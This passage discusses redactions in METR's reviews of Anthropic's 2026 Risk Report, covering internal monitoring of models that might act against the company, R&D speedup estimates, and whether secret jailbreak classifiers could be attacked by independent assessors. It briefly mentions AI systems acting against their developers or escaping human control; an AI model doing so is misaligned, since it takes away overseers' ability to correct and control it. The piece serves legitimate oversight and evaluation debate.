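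One of these reviews covered a report section that deals partly with detectors. Anthropic monitors what its own models do inside the company, in case they act against its wishes. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August describes this monitoring, its limitations and how the company evaluated it. The public version has redactions, but METR's reviewers could read the internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on that internal version, which is Anthropic's own account, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

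Anthropic did redact METR's next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is commercial secrecy rather than hiding a detector from attackers, but it still shows how redaction can keep important evidence from readers. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

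A short public statement can mislead without being false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

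Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement lets readers know whether they are missing something without weakening a company's security. Readers still can't tell from it whether the secrecy was justified, which an assessor might not examine. METR didn't examine this in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report that also relied on private evidence.

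Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private access can replace publication. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an assessor has to rely on judgment rather than check a company's claims against a standard. If nobody else can see the evidence, the field can't use it to develop standards.

This objection is weaker for jailbreak detectors, because detection rates and false positive rates are easier to measure. An assessor with full access could attack a secret classifier as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the published ones, then report how often the attacks succeeded and how much effort they took, without revealing the classifier's method. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by having the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan and the UK's AI Safety Institute attack other prototypes of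 its classifiers, but its post on the 2025 tests thanked them without giving their results.
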